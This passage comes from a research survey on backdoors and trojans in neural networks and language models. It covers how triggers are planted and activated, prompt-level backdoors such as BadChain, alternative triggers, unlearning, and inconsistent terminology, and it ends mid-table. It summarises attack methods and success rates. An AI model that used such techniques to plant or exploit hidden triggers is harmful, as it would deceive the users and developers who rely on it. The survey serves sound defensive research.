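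Whether fine-tuning activates a planted behaviour also depends on the training data. One of their compromised models, built to insert an advertising phrase, did so in 0.3 per cent of answers before fine-tuning, 65.3 per cent after training on mathematics problems, and 0.6 per cent after training on a general set of instructions. *All-in-One* (2026) found a similar split for an attack that wasn't aimed at fine-tuning. A hundred steps of training on Wikipedia text activated the planted behaviour 93 per cent of the time. With training on programming exercises, the rate never exceeded 14 per cent at the points measured, and the behaviour had disappeared by step 400. If fine-tuning is a trigger, it works only under certain conditions, which nobody has yet described precisely.

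### Does a trigger have machinery of its own?

Gu and colleagues explained their backdoor by imagining a second network that detects only the trigger and overrides the first. Researchers can now use language models to check how far that explanation holds. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose makers had planted harmless triggers. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German.

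The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in the text to another. They ran the model on a text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the first French or German token became. The ten heads with the largest effect were the "trigger heads". They found ten "language heads" in the same way without any trigger, by comparing English text with text already in the target language. The overlap between the two sets is the Jaccard index,

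$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two sets together. Five shared heads out of ten give 5/15, or 0.33, which was the figure for French in the 8-billion model. German had six, which gives 6/14, or 0.43. Over all sizes and both languages the index lay between 0.18 and 0.43, so the sets shared between three and six heads. Chance would give less than 0.01.

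Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over the model's existing language components and don't form new circuits. The first claim is well supported, but the second is slightly overstated, because four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads. Removing the shared heads clearly damaged the model's predictions in German, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data.

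*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, qualifies this conclusion. It splits the internal values of the two smaller models into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Some features indicated almost perfectly whether the trigger was present, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features did control the change. In the best runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, switching off a group of these cut the share of French continuations by 79 percentage points, and strengthening a single one made the model continue up to 95 per cent of ordinary English prompts in French. German was much harder to induce this way.

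So the models seem to have learned something specific that recognises the Latin words and feeds into machinery they use anyway. This fits the narrow sense of "backdoor", a connection between a trigger and a behaviour, better than the idea of a hidden second program. It may not hold for every target behaviour. These models routinely produce French, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

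### When the tampering is only in the prompt

Some attacks called backdoors leave the model unchanged. People often put a few worked examples into a prompt to show a language model how to reason step by step. In *BadChain* (2024), some of these examples contain a trigger and an extra step that leads to the attacker's answer. If a later question contains the trigger, the model tends to reproduce the extra step. The paper calls this a backdoor attack that needs no access to the training data or the model's parameters. It reports average success rates from 76.6 per cent on Llama 2 to 97.0 per cent on GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested.

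There is a fair case for the name. Users seldom deal with a bare model. They deal with a model together with a prompt that somebody else wrote. If $s^*$ is the tampered prompt, the user in effect has the function

$$g(u) = f(s^*, u),$$

and $g$ meets both of the attacker's original conditions, a normal answer to ordinary questions and the attacker's answer to questions with the trigger. Hu and colleagues describe attacks that hide such instructions in customised assistants, or in the system prompt that a developer sets for everyone. A customer who can't see the prompt is in much the same position as the buyer of the tampered road-sign network. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) accordingly has a category for backdoor attacks without fine-tuning, with *BadChain* in it.

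The case against calling *BadChain* a backdoor is that it changes only $g$, not $f$. The same network has no hidden behaviour when the prompt is clean, and inspecting its weights could not reveal the problem. Deleting the examples from the prompt removes the problem completely, whereas the behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* survived retraining. Hu and colleagues' own definition requires attackers to implant triggers in training samples, which *BadChain* doesn't do. Once they drop that requirement, their category becomes very loose. It includes SLEEK, a method for recovering knowledge that a model was supposed to have forgotten, for which they describe no trigger. It also includes a suffix that makes an unmodified model skip its reasoning, which is closer to an adversarial example, or to the "universal adversarial triggers" that researchers find by search in models nobody has tampered with.

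Writers can mostly avoid the dispute by naming the thing that has the backdoor. An assistant built on a *BadChain* prompt has a backdoor, but the underlying model does not. Calling the model "backdoored" would lead a defender to look for tampering in the model instead of the prompt. The category names in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) can cause a related mistake. The paper sorts attacks by the stage at which the attacker manipulates data, but its names for the groups (input-triggered, prompt-triggered, instruction-triggered and demonstration-triggered) seem to describe where the trigger is. In *BadChain*, the attacker tampers with the demonstrations, but the trigger is in the question.

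### Which tests from image research still work

Position is still worth testing, though it has mattered less in text than in Li and colleagues' pictures, where moving a square by three pixels broke the attack. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger's place in the prompt made very little difference. *BadEngram* (2026) tested several changes to a trigger made of rare tokens:

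| Trigger as tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 96.60 per cent |
| Moved left | 93.83 |
| Moved right | 95.05 |
| First five tokens only | 79.75 |
| Tokens in reverse order | 0.12 |
| Tokens shuffled | 0.08 |

Token order matters here, and it has no exact equivalent in the experiments on moving a patch. *BadEngram* attacks a memory component that responds to short runs of tokens, so backdoors in other models may depend less on token order.

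A trigger's appearance also carries over to language models, as its wording, but the evidence conflicts on whether different wording can work in its place. In *BadEngram*, an unrelated block of rare tokens had almost no effect. The study of neuron pruning found that words quite different from the planted trigger could also elicit harmful answers. *Semantic Containment* therefore overgeneralizes when it says that any paraphrase would eliminate a classical backdoor, unlike its own robust triggers. Whether a substitute works seems to depend on the attack, so a tester has to try some.

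Repetition is a rough counterpart to faintness. In *BadReasoner* (2025), the trigger makes a model reason for longer than it needs to, and repeating the trigger makes the reasoning longer still. The training data contained at most three repetitions, yet a fourth lengthened the reasoning further. A yes-or-no test $P(x)$ can't represent this effect, so the trigger has to be described with a number instead, such as the number of repetitions.

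Classes of host input are harder to carry over because a general-purpose model doesn't sort its inputs into classes, but the kind of request can take their place. Zhang and colleagues' models still answered about 97 per cent or more of harmless requests normally after the word "dormant" had appeared, so the trigger's effect depends on the request being harmful. Clean accuracy still applies where questions have right answers. For a general assistant, Das and colleagues use the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination, but a bias about one politician would hardly change that score.

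The attack success rate needs the most care, because Zhang and colleagues count only conversations in which the model wrote "dormant", which happened in 22 to 65 per cent of attempts. For one version of Google's Gemma model, they report a rate of 100 per cent, which measures how reliably the backdoor works once the model has written the word. The model wrote it in only 22 per cent of attempts, so an attacker who tried once would have about a 22 per cent chance of success.

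Comparison with an untampered model matters more for language models than for road signs, because untampered language models also show some of these behaviours. In one of Gloaguen and colleagues' compromised models, 14.2 per cent of attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded before fine-tuning on programming exercises, and 82.8 per cent succeeded afterwards. In the untampered version, the rate rose from 13.9 to 32.6 per cent, so fine-tuning alone would account for a good part of the compromised model's rise.

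## Can a model have a trigger that nobody planted?

The answer depends on whether a backdoor is defined by its history or by the model's behaviour. If it is defined by history, somebody must have put it there, so an untampered model has no triggers, however oddly it behaves. The behavioural definition says a model has a backdoor if some small feature of the input reliably changes its answer to a particular wrong one, even if nobody intended it.

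The definition of a trigger that Abad and colleagues give is behavioural. In symbols, with a distance $d$ and two small numbers $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, an operation $\pi$ has to meet two conditions:

$$d(\pi(x), x) \le \varepsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[f(\pi(x)) = y_t] \ge 1 - \varepsilon_2.$$

The formula contains only the finished model $f$. It has no term for poisoned data or an attacker, although the rest of the paper is about poisoned models.

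The two definitions agree on the tampered road-sign network but disagree in both directions on other real models. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier trained on the ordinary ImageNet data answer "tennis ball". They write that most definitions would count this as a backdoor attack, even though nobody tampered with the training data. In the opposite case, a planted trigger does nothing. Pang and colleagues poisoned networks with the faint, randomly placed patch, which worked no better than guessing, so a tester who looked only at the networks' behaviour would have found no backdoor.

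### Triggers found by search

Adversarial examples are the largest group of disputed cases. An attacker takes a finished network and one picture, works out which small change to each pixel would raise the score of the wrong answer, and repeats the step until the answer flips. The change usually works only on that picture. A universal perturbation is a single change that works on most pictures. The difference lies in the order of the choices:

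$$\text{for each } x \text{ there is a } \delta_x \text{ with } f(x + \delta_x) = y_t,$$

$$\text{there is one } \delta \text{ with } f(x + \delta) = y_t \text{ for most } x.$$

The second line is nearly the condition for a trigger that works on any host picture. If its success rate is high enough, a universal perturbation meets the behavioural definition just as a planted patch does. Strictly, the first line can also meet this definition, because $\pi$ may be any function of the input, including one that runs a new search for each picture.

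In 2019 Wallace and colleagues named the textual version "universal adversarial triggers". These are short sequences of tokens that push an untampered language model towards a chosen output when placed before almost any input, and "trigger" describes only this effect. To find one, a search starts with filler words and repeatedly swaps in tokens that raise the average probability of the chosen output across a batch of inputs.

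A tiny change can flip the answer of a network that copes well with blur and noise. Abad and colleagues assume that both the model and the trigger withstand small disturbances. If every small change left the answer alone, the trigger would too, because it is itself a small change. So they require only that *most* small changes have no effect. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and random noise almost never pushes all of them in the one combination that changes the answer. A search, or an attacker who trained the network, can find that combination.

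*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that its planted backdoors still differ in kind from adversarial examples that arise naturally. Using one of its backdoors requires a secret key known only to the malicious trainer and the trainer's friends, while potentially anyone can exploit a natural adversarial example. The trainer can plant a backdoor even where the honest training method is guaranteed to produce no adversarial examples, and can do so by changing only the random numbers used in training. The backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the input, roughly $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$, compared with $\sqrt{d}$ for a natural adversarial example, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. For a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image, $\sqrt{d}$ is 100 and $d^{0.1}$ is about 2.5.

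These are properties of one mathematical construction, and the yellow square lacks the most important of them, because anyone who sees it on a stop sign can copy it. A secret key therefore can't be what identifies planted triggers in general. The construction also makes the definition by history hard to apply. The tampered model looks exactly like the untampered one, so a buyer may have no test that could show whether somebody planted a backdoor.

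### "Natural Trojans" in the TrojAI programme

The programme's final report uses both definitions. In their summary, Reese and colleagues describe AI Trojans as backdoors "intentionally embedded" in a model, then warn of "Natural Trojans" that models develop on their own by learning incorrect shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. If the first statement is a definition, a natural Trojan is impossible. In the chapter on methods, they define a Trojan by a specific response to a specific trigger, without mentioning intent. They prefer "natural vulnerabilities" in the chapter on image models, because "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate, but treat natural Trojans as one of two types of Trojan in the chapter on language models.

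The methods chapter describes a weakness in its own definition. If a network consistently gets one category wrong, a tester can't easily tell whether the cause is a Trojan or bad training. If a patch on the picture causes strong misclassification, it could be a planted trigger or an adversarial example. The programme's builders dealt with this by making their models as accurate as they could and training them to resist adversarial attack, so that planted triggers would stand out. In effect, they chose models on which the two definitions were more likely to agree, but someone who downloads an ordinary model can't count on that agreement.

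One experiment measured how well they agreed. The researchers searched each traffic-sign model from a late round, tampered or clean, for a patch that would produce a consistent wrong answer. They ran the search five times per model, from different random starts. Some patches lay on the sign and others in the top right corner of the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5 to 15 per cent of it, similar in size to the polygons the builders had planted.

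Large patches fooled both groups of models. The largest background patch was 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel picture, and the networks apparently treated it as the main sign. The small patches on the sign were more informative because they worked very well on some tampered models. The researchers examined those that succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. For pictures from a class with a planted trigger, 73 per cent of these patches led to the planted target label, and most of them looked similar to the planted polygon. For classes without a planted trigger, 18 per cent led to a planted target. The search had evidently rediscovered much of what the builders had planted.

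When the researchers excluded patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, clean and tampered models were about equally easy to fool. They say that no small patch on the sign then exceeded 80 per cent success, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. (Read literally, their sentence on this limit covers the patches that did share a label, which contradicts their earlier results.) The content of a patch also mattered. In the background, black or random-noise patches never worked at any size. On the sign, black patches sometimes worked, but patches from the search always did better.

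Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, but their results support only a difference in strength, measured with one form of patch on models trained to resist attack. If triggers are defined by behaviour, the definition needs a threshold for "reliably". None of these clean models has a trigger of the planted kind at a threshold of 90 per cent, but some may at a lower one.

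A second study looked for features that a scene may already contain. It defines a natural vulnerability as a feature whose change alters the model's answer while the true class stays the same. In its main example, a network has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so an army could build one on its base to make the base look like a school from above. To find such features, the researchers compared error rates on pictures of one class with and without some attribute:

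$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^{*}(1-p^{*})\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}.$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in the two groups of pictures, $n$ and $n'$ are the sizes of the groups, and $p^{*}$ is the error rate in the two groups combined. A score far from zero means chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

They applied this to a network that classified satellite pictures into about 60 kinds of site with 67 per cent accuracy. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when they compared pictures taken between eight and nine o'clock with all the others. It was −15.5 for longitudes from 30 to 60 degrees east, where the network made fewer errors.

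These scores don't show that the network has anything like a trigger. They grow with the number of pictures as well as the size of the effect. In an invented example, error rates of 40 and 20 per cent in groups of 100 pictures give a score of about 3.1, while rates of 40 and 35 per cent in groups of 10,000 give about 7.3. The researchers tried many windows of time and longitude and reported the most extreme score. Their method also assumes that the attributes are independent, which is doubtful for cloud cover and month. An error rate that varies with the hour doesn't lead to any particular wrong answer. If uneven accuracy were enough for a natural Trojan, nearly every model would have one.

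The chapter on language models describes natural Trojans as harmful behaviour that comes from patterns in untampered training data, with the pattern serving as a "proxy trigger". But its two experiments use only models with planted triggers and one clean model for comparison, and neither examines a natural Trojan. The better controlled experiment compared a clean version of the Gemma 2 model with two poisoned versions, one with the trigger "thick" and the other with "seriously". On five prompts per trigger, later tokens gave each trigger word more attention weight in the model poisoned with that word than in the other two. This is a useful internal sign of tampering, though it was tested on very few prompts.

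### Unplanted triggers for a planted backdoor

A tampered model can also respond to patterns that its attacker never thought of, which Abad and colleagues call alternative triggers. They planted backdoors in two kinds of image network, using four methods, and then searched for other inputs that would activate the backdoors.

Their search starts from the network's internal features, the 512 numbers that the last layer uses to choose a label. They average these features over clean pictures and again over the same pictures with the planted trigger. The "backdoor direction" is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one. For example, with only two features, a clean average of (1, 2) and a triggered average of (4, 6) differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new picture whose features have moved from (1, 2) to (2.5, 4) is halfway to the triggered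 average.

When the researchers moved the features of 100 clean pictures along this direction by hand, the average probability of the target label rose from about 7 per cent to about 90 per cent at six-tenths of the full distance, and almost to 100 at the end. They then looked for small changes to the pixels that would have a similar effect, by maximizing

$$J(x) = -\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y_t) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle.$$

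The first term favours a high probability for the label $y_t$, which makes the cross-entropy (CE) small. The second favours features $\varphi(x)$ that lie far along the backdoor direction $d$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. The search succeeded on 92 to 100 per cent of pictures on CIFAR-10 and 63 to 99 per cent on TinyImageNet.

They also repaired some of the models with two published defences and searched again. BAN retrains a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean network. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

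| Planted trigger | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Faint second image | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Slight warping | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Pattern that differs for each picture | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

These figures are high, though lower than the "over 90 per cent" in the paper's introduction. It is unclear whether the alternative triggers use the backdoor at all, because the search makes a new one for each picture, just as an ordinary adversarial attack does, and ordinary attacks also fool clean networks. Abad and colleagues report no targeted attack on a clean network for comparison. The only triggers they tested on clean networks were the planted patterns, which worked no better than chance. They took this to confirm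 that clean networks have no backdoor region, but it shows only that those patterns don't work on clean networks.

The second term in the search is supposed to settle the matter by keeping the search along the backdoor direction. But that direction leads towards the target label, and any picture that comes to look like the target class presumably moves the same way. Comparing the backdoor direction with one computed from genuine pictures of that class would have shown how closely the two match. The abstract also claims a proof that alternative triggers must exist, but the text offers an interpretation that rests on assumptions about the features.

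One result suggests that a planted backdoor differs from a general weakness. When the researchers attacked the tampered networks without aiming at any label, the backdoor's target label was among the least common wrong answers. For most pictures, the backdoor isn't the nearest way to a mistake, so a defender who sees no bias towards one label can't conclude that the network is clean.

If alternative triggers do use the planted connection, then under a definition based on history the connection is planted but the new pattern, which nobody chose, is not. This is a reason to use "backdoor" in its strict sense, for the learned connection, and "trigger" for anything that activates it. If the backdoor were defined by the planted pattern, NAD would count as having removed it from the network in the first row, even though other changes to the picture still produced the attacker's answer 63 per cent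 of the time.

### Removing one backdoor and losing another

Language models offer a different way to separate patterns from mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) studied six models, each with up to eight backdoors. Every trigger was a string of three rare words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made it cheerful or gloomy, two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two put the output in all capitals or all lowercase.

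To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which one sample in a hundred contained its trigger string, followed by the text's normal continuation. The model learned to ignore the string. They then tested all the other triggers on 1,000 new texts.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also disabled the French one. Removing "BOB" barely affected the French backdoor. The same training without any triggers disabled nothing, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. The main exceptions were the two fixed-sentence backdoors, which survived nearly every removal aimed at another kind of behaviour. In the larger Gaperon model, whose makers had planted the language triggers during its original training, removing either language backdoor disabled the other, and removing the lowercase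 backdoor weakened both.

Bouger and colleagues explain this by the changes that each removal makes inside the model. They measure how far each component's output moves, which gives each removal a profile, and add up the differences between two profiles to get the distance between them. For example, if removing French moves three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and removing German moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the distance is 0.2. If removing "BOB" moves them by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, its distance from French is 1.2. The closer another removal's profile was to that of a backdoor's own removal, the less often that backdoor still worked. The average rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Qwen and Llama models, and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The measure is crude because it records how far a component moves but ignores the direction.

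Several planted patterns may share part of a mechanism, so that a model with eight triggers has fewer than eight separate backdoors. This would fit the earlier finding, by some of the same researchers, that the Gaperon triggers rely on components the model already uses for French and German. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to ignore strings of three odd words in general. The fixed sentences survived even though their triggers have the same form, which is evidence against the simplest version of that idea. A better test would be to train the model to ignore three rare words that had never been a trigger.

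### Is a backdoor only a strong feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell planted triggers from natural ones by examining the training data. Many defences look for poisoned examples as outliers. That requires a description of unpoisoned data, which nobody has for photographs.

To illustrate the difficulty, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the label "cat" in place. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to another kind of picture. Each altered example was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, and unaltered photographs could show the same thing. A detector that flagged these pictures would have no principled reason to ignore other accidental regularities, such as the tennis balls. They argue that, without further assumptions, looking for a trigger is the same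 task as looking for any other feature.

The assumption they propose is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature $\phi$ is any yes-or-no property of a picture. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how well a network does, on average, on pictures with the feature that it has not seen, when exactly $k$ of its training pictures have the feature. "Well" here means agreement with the labels in the training set, which for poisoned pictures may be false. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

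$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Suppose $p$ training pictures contain the trigger. The assumption is that, at some set fraction of $p$, the trigger is stronger by a fixed margin than every other feature found in $p$ pictures. The justification is that an effective attack must raise $g$ from a low value to a high one, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere.

The word "somewhere" is the weak point. Suppose 100 pictures carry a yellow square, and the network's confidence in the false label rises evenly from 5 per cent with none of these pictures to 95 per cent with 40, then stays there. At 30 pictures, each new one adds 2.25 percentage points. At 50, a new one adds nothing, so the square has a strength of zero even though the backdoor still works.

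This happened in one of their own tests. They poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways and, for each, trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data. They used these networks to estimate the trigger's strength on every picture, then checked how often the estimate was higher for poisoned pictures than for clean ones. A score of 100 means always, and guessing would give 50. Seven settings scored between 97.0 and 99.9, but the eighth, with 5 per cent of the pictures poisoned, scored 60.9. A random half of the data already contained so many poisoned pictures that adding more made no difference. The score rose to 99.3 when they used random subsets of 30 per cent instead. They could correct the subset size because they knew which pictures they had poisoned, but a defender doesn't know this.

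That check also measures only the trigger's own strength, without comparing it with a rival feature. A harder test was to search for the group of pictures with the strongest effect on one another, without using any information about which were poisoned. The search's scores ranged from 74.4 to 95.5. The researchers then deleted the most suspicious tenth of the data, or fifth in the difficult setting, and trained again. The retrained networks correctly classified 83 to 85 per cent of pictures with the trigger in all eight settings, whereas the figure had previously been as low as 11 per cent. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

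Their comparison with older methods qualifies this success. One of those methods, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve a network's performance on clean ones. On pictures with the trigger, it did slightly better than their method in six of the eight settings and slightly worse in one. In the remaining setting it did much worse, at 71 per cent against 85. Their claim that every defence needs some assumption therefore looks better supported than the particular assumption they chose.

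The argument also applies only to someone who has just the data set. A company that kept its original photographs could compare them with the training set and see which hats somebody had pasted in. Khaddaj and colleagues show that the history can be impossible to recover from the pictures, but it can still matter. They accept that if some natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first. Flagging the strongest feature first makes sense for an owner who wants a network that no small sign can steer. It is little use to a customer who suspects the contractor of fraud, because the method might delete the pictures of tennis balls and leave the contractor's pictures in the data.

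## How do surveys, glossaries and research programmes define the terms?

Most surveys treat "Trojan" and "backdoor" as synonyms. Some writers use "Trojan attack" for the act of putting a backdoor into a model, and a few give the two words different meanings. Several authors switch between these usages within a few pages, and the US government's glossary of the field combines two of them in a single entry.

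### Two names for one thing

Goldblum and colleagues treat the two names as synonyms. They distinguish these attacks from the other kinds of poisoning in their survey by the fact that the attacker also has some access to the inputs once the model is in use. Pang and colleagues named their software platform TrojanZoo, say it is for evaluating "neural backdoors", and call the tampered networks "trojan models".

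The lack of precise definitions that Hussain and colleagues complained of makes it hard, in their view, for researchers to build on one another's findings. (They also point to the attack success rate, which two of the papers they surveyed calculate in different ways.)

They responded with eighteen numbered definitions in three tiers, covering what a trojan consists of, how it gets into a model, and how to measure attacks and defences. Some of these definitions settle ambiguities. For instance, they distinguish the trigger from the "trigger operation", the act of putting the trigger into an input. They also distinguish data poisoning from "model manipulation", in which the attacker changes the weights or architecture directly.

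Hussain and colleagues use "backdoor" and "trojan" interchangeably in their survey. A footnote explains that they are following a highly cited work by Gao and colleagues. Their definition of a trigger extends this to the longer phrases. Because Gao and colleagues had used "trojan trigger", Hussain and colleagues reason that "backdoor trigger" must mean the same thing. That follows only if nobody has given either phrase a meaning of its own. Hussain and colleagues adopted this usage as a convention, so it isn't evidence of how other researchers use the phrases.

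Two later works on models of code repeat the definition in nearly the same words. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023) adds the example of a bug-detection model that reports code as "safe" after an attacker inserts a statement that has no effect on the program. *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) also repeats the step from "trojan trigger" to "backdoor trigger", again citing Gao and colleagues. Because the three works share text, they are weaker evidence of a consensus than three independent definitions would be.

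Hussain and colleagues were trying to tidy the vocabulary, but they also added to it. They sort triggers into 16 types and mark 13 of these as new. Two of the new terms, "targeted trigger" and "untargeted trigger", conflict with "targeted backdoor", which they note other work uses as a name for a backdoor. They call a trigger "targeted" if the attacker adds it only to training samples with a certain property, such as code by a particular developer, and "untargeted" if the attacker picks the samples at random. A "targeted backdoor" can therefore have an "untargeted trigger".

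### A Trojan attack that plants a backdoor

Other authors combine the two words. *TABOR*, whose name comes partly from "TrojAn Backdoor", defines a "trojan backdoor" as a hidden pattern in a network that activates when an input contains the right trigger. It describes *BadNets* and "Trojan Attack" (the method of Liu, Ma and colleagues) as two ways to insert a trojan backdoor.

The same paper uses "trojan" in at least four senses. "Trojan attacks" in lower case refers to the whole family, including *BadNets*, while "Trojan Attack" with capitals refers to one member of it. In the description of *BadNets*, "a trojan" is the sticky note or patch of pixels that the attacker implants into the training images. The account of Trojan Attack begins with a "natural trojan", which the attacker finds inside the model before tampering with it.

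In their 2024 survey, Jin, Wen and colleagues reverse the word order with the keyword "backdoor Trojan". The compound might mean a backdoor that arrived through a Trojan, or it might just be meant to help people who search for either word find the paper.

*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) seems to relate the two terms more clearly, but it doesn't use them consistently. It describes a Trojan attack as letting an attacker "induce a backdoor" in a model. Read literally, the Trojan is the attack and the backdoor is its result. But in a scenario where a user downloads a ready-made network, it calls what the network may already contain "a Trojan" in the text and "a pre-deployed backdoor" in the caption to the matching picture.

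Wang and colleagues also describe an "Optical Trojan" by Boloor and colleagues, in which the attacker fits a tampered lens to a camera. The network misbehaves only when the lens is active and makes the trigger visible. Here the name refers to equipment outside the network.

*Securing AI-based Healthcare Systems using Blockchain Technology* (2022) has a section headed "Trojan/Backdoor Attack", which suggests that the words are synonyms. In the section's first sentence, a trojan attack works by inserting a backdoor, so the backdoor is the result of the attack. A few lines later, the network malfunctions only when "triggered by a trojan", so "trojan" now means the trigger. The same passage wrongly places adversarial attacks in the training phase, so it isn't a strong authority on terminology.

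*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* describes trojaning as one of several ways to carry out a backdoor attack. Of the works here that treat one term as broader than the other, it is the only one that gives examples of both backdoor attacks that use trojaning and backdoor attacks that don't.

### Names for different things

A few authors distinguish "Trojan" from "backdoor", though they disagree about the difference. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses "the Trojan attack" as the proper name of the attack by Liu, Ma and colleagues, so the difference there is one of method. The paper's own backdoor attack adds no trigger to the input, so any definition of a backdoor that requires one would exclude it.

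*Deep Learning Model Security* (2024) distinguishes "traditional Trojans", which mainly attack operating systems and network services, from backdoor attacks, which have spread to machine learning. On this view the road-sign classifier has a backdoor. It might also have a newer kind of Trojan, since the distinction covers only "traditional" ones.

The same book traces backdoor attacks to the Trojan horse on the grounds that both wait for a hidden trigger condition. Only some Trojan horses do this. A Trojan horse can also be a game that copies the player's passwords as soon as it starts.

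### The NIST glossary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its guide to attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, defines a trojan as a malicious modification to a model that is hard to detect, may look harmless, and alters what the system does "upon a signal from an attacker". It defines a backdoor pattern as "a transformation or insertion applied to a data sample" that sets off the attacker's chosen behaviour in a poisoned model, and gives a square of white pixels as an example.

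The entry for "trojan" ends by stating that the word "may be used interchangeably with backdoor pattern". NIST's online glossary has separate entries for *trojan* and *backdoor pattern*, and both repeat the 2025 wording, including that last sentence.

The two definitions describe different kinds of thing. If an honest network has the weights $\theta$ and the tampered network has the weights $\theta'$, the trojan is the change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The backdoor pattern is the change from an ordinary picture $x$ to the altered picture $T(x)$. Either change can happen without the other, which gives four cases for an idealized stop sign:

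| | Ordinary picture, $x$ | Picture with the square, $T(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network, $f_\theta$ | "Stop" | "Stop" |
| Tampered network, $f_{\theta'}$ | "Stop" | "Speed limit" |

Whether there is a trojan determines the row, and whether there is a backdoor pattern determines the column. The wrong answer needs both.

The entry for "trojan" also depends on this difference. In it, Vassilev and colleagues write that the trigger must be rare in normal use so that users don't become suspicious. The trigger is the attacker's signal, which in the white-square example is the backdoor pattern. If a trojan were the same thing as a backdoor pattern, the pattern would have to activate itself.

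In the last sentence, "backdoor pattern" is probably a mistake for "backdoor", though this is a guess. The glossary has entries for "backdoor pattern" and "backdoor poisoning attack" but none for "backdoor" or "trigger", so there was no better entry to refer to. The correction would make the entry consistent with most surveys.

In the guide's main text, Vassilev and colleagues list the powers an attacker may have, and mention someone who controls a model by "generating a Trojan trigger and inserting it in the model". So the guide puts the trigger in the data sample when it uses the term "backdoor pattern", and in the model when it uses "Trojan trigger". Elsewhere, Vassilev and colleagues put "Trojaned" in quotation marks, as other researchers' word for a model with a backdoor, but on the next page they use it themselves without quotation marks.

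The definition of a backdoor pattern is also narrower than the attacks the guide covers. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. That leaves out naturally occurring triggers such as a green car, yet the guide mentions "semantic" triggers as a difficulty for existing defences. The entry for "backdoor poisoning attack" would cover the green car, because its wording is about inputs that "follow" a backdoor pattern, and an unaltered picture can follow one.

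### What changed between the two editions

NIST (2024) published the previous edition, which has 2023 in its number, only fourteen months earlier. Its glossary defined trojans as malicious code or logic in a software or hardware system, typically there without the knowledge of the organisation that owns or develops the system. This is the older meaning from computer security. The glossary did not list the word as interchangeable with "backdoor pattern", and a reader could easily have kept the two apart, since a trojan was a piece of code and a backdoor pattern was a pattern in a picture.

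Even then the entry was only partly about ordinary software, because it ended with the condition that the trigger must be rare enough not to affect "the normal effectiveness of the AI". That condition may have come from TrojAI, whose documentation has a very similar one and whose tests NIST ran.

The 2025 edition improved both definitions. It moved the trojan from the code to the model, where machine-learning researchers would expect it. It widened the backdoor pattern from something inserted to any transformation, which covers triggers such as a slight warping of the whole image. It also replaced "misclassification" with behaviour of any kind, which suits language models. Its example no longer makes the mistake of describing the white square as something added to a "target label". But the same edition also added the sentence that treats the two terms as interchangeable.

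Vassilev and colleagues listed "trojan attack" and "backdoor attack" as separate keywords in the earlier edition, but the 2025 edition lists neither.

### The definitions side by side

The table sorts the main definitions by how they relate the two words.

| Relation | Source | Trojan | Backdoor | Trigger |
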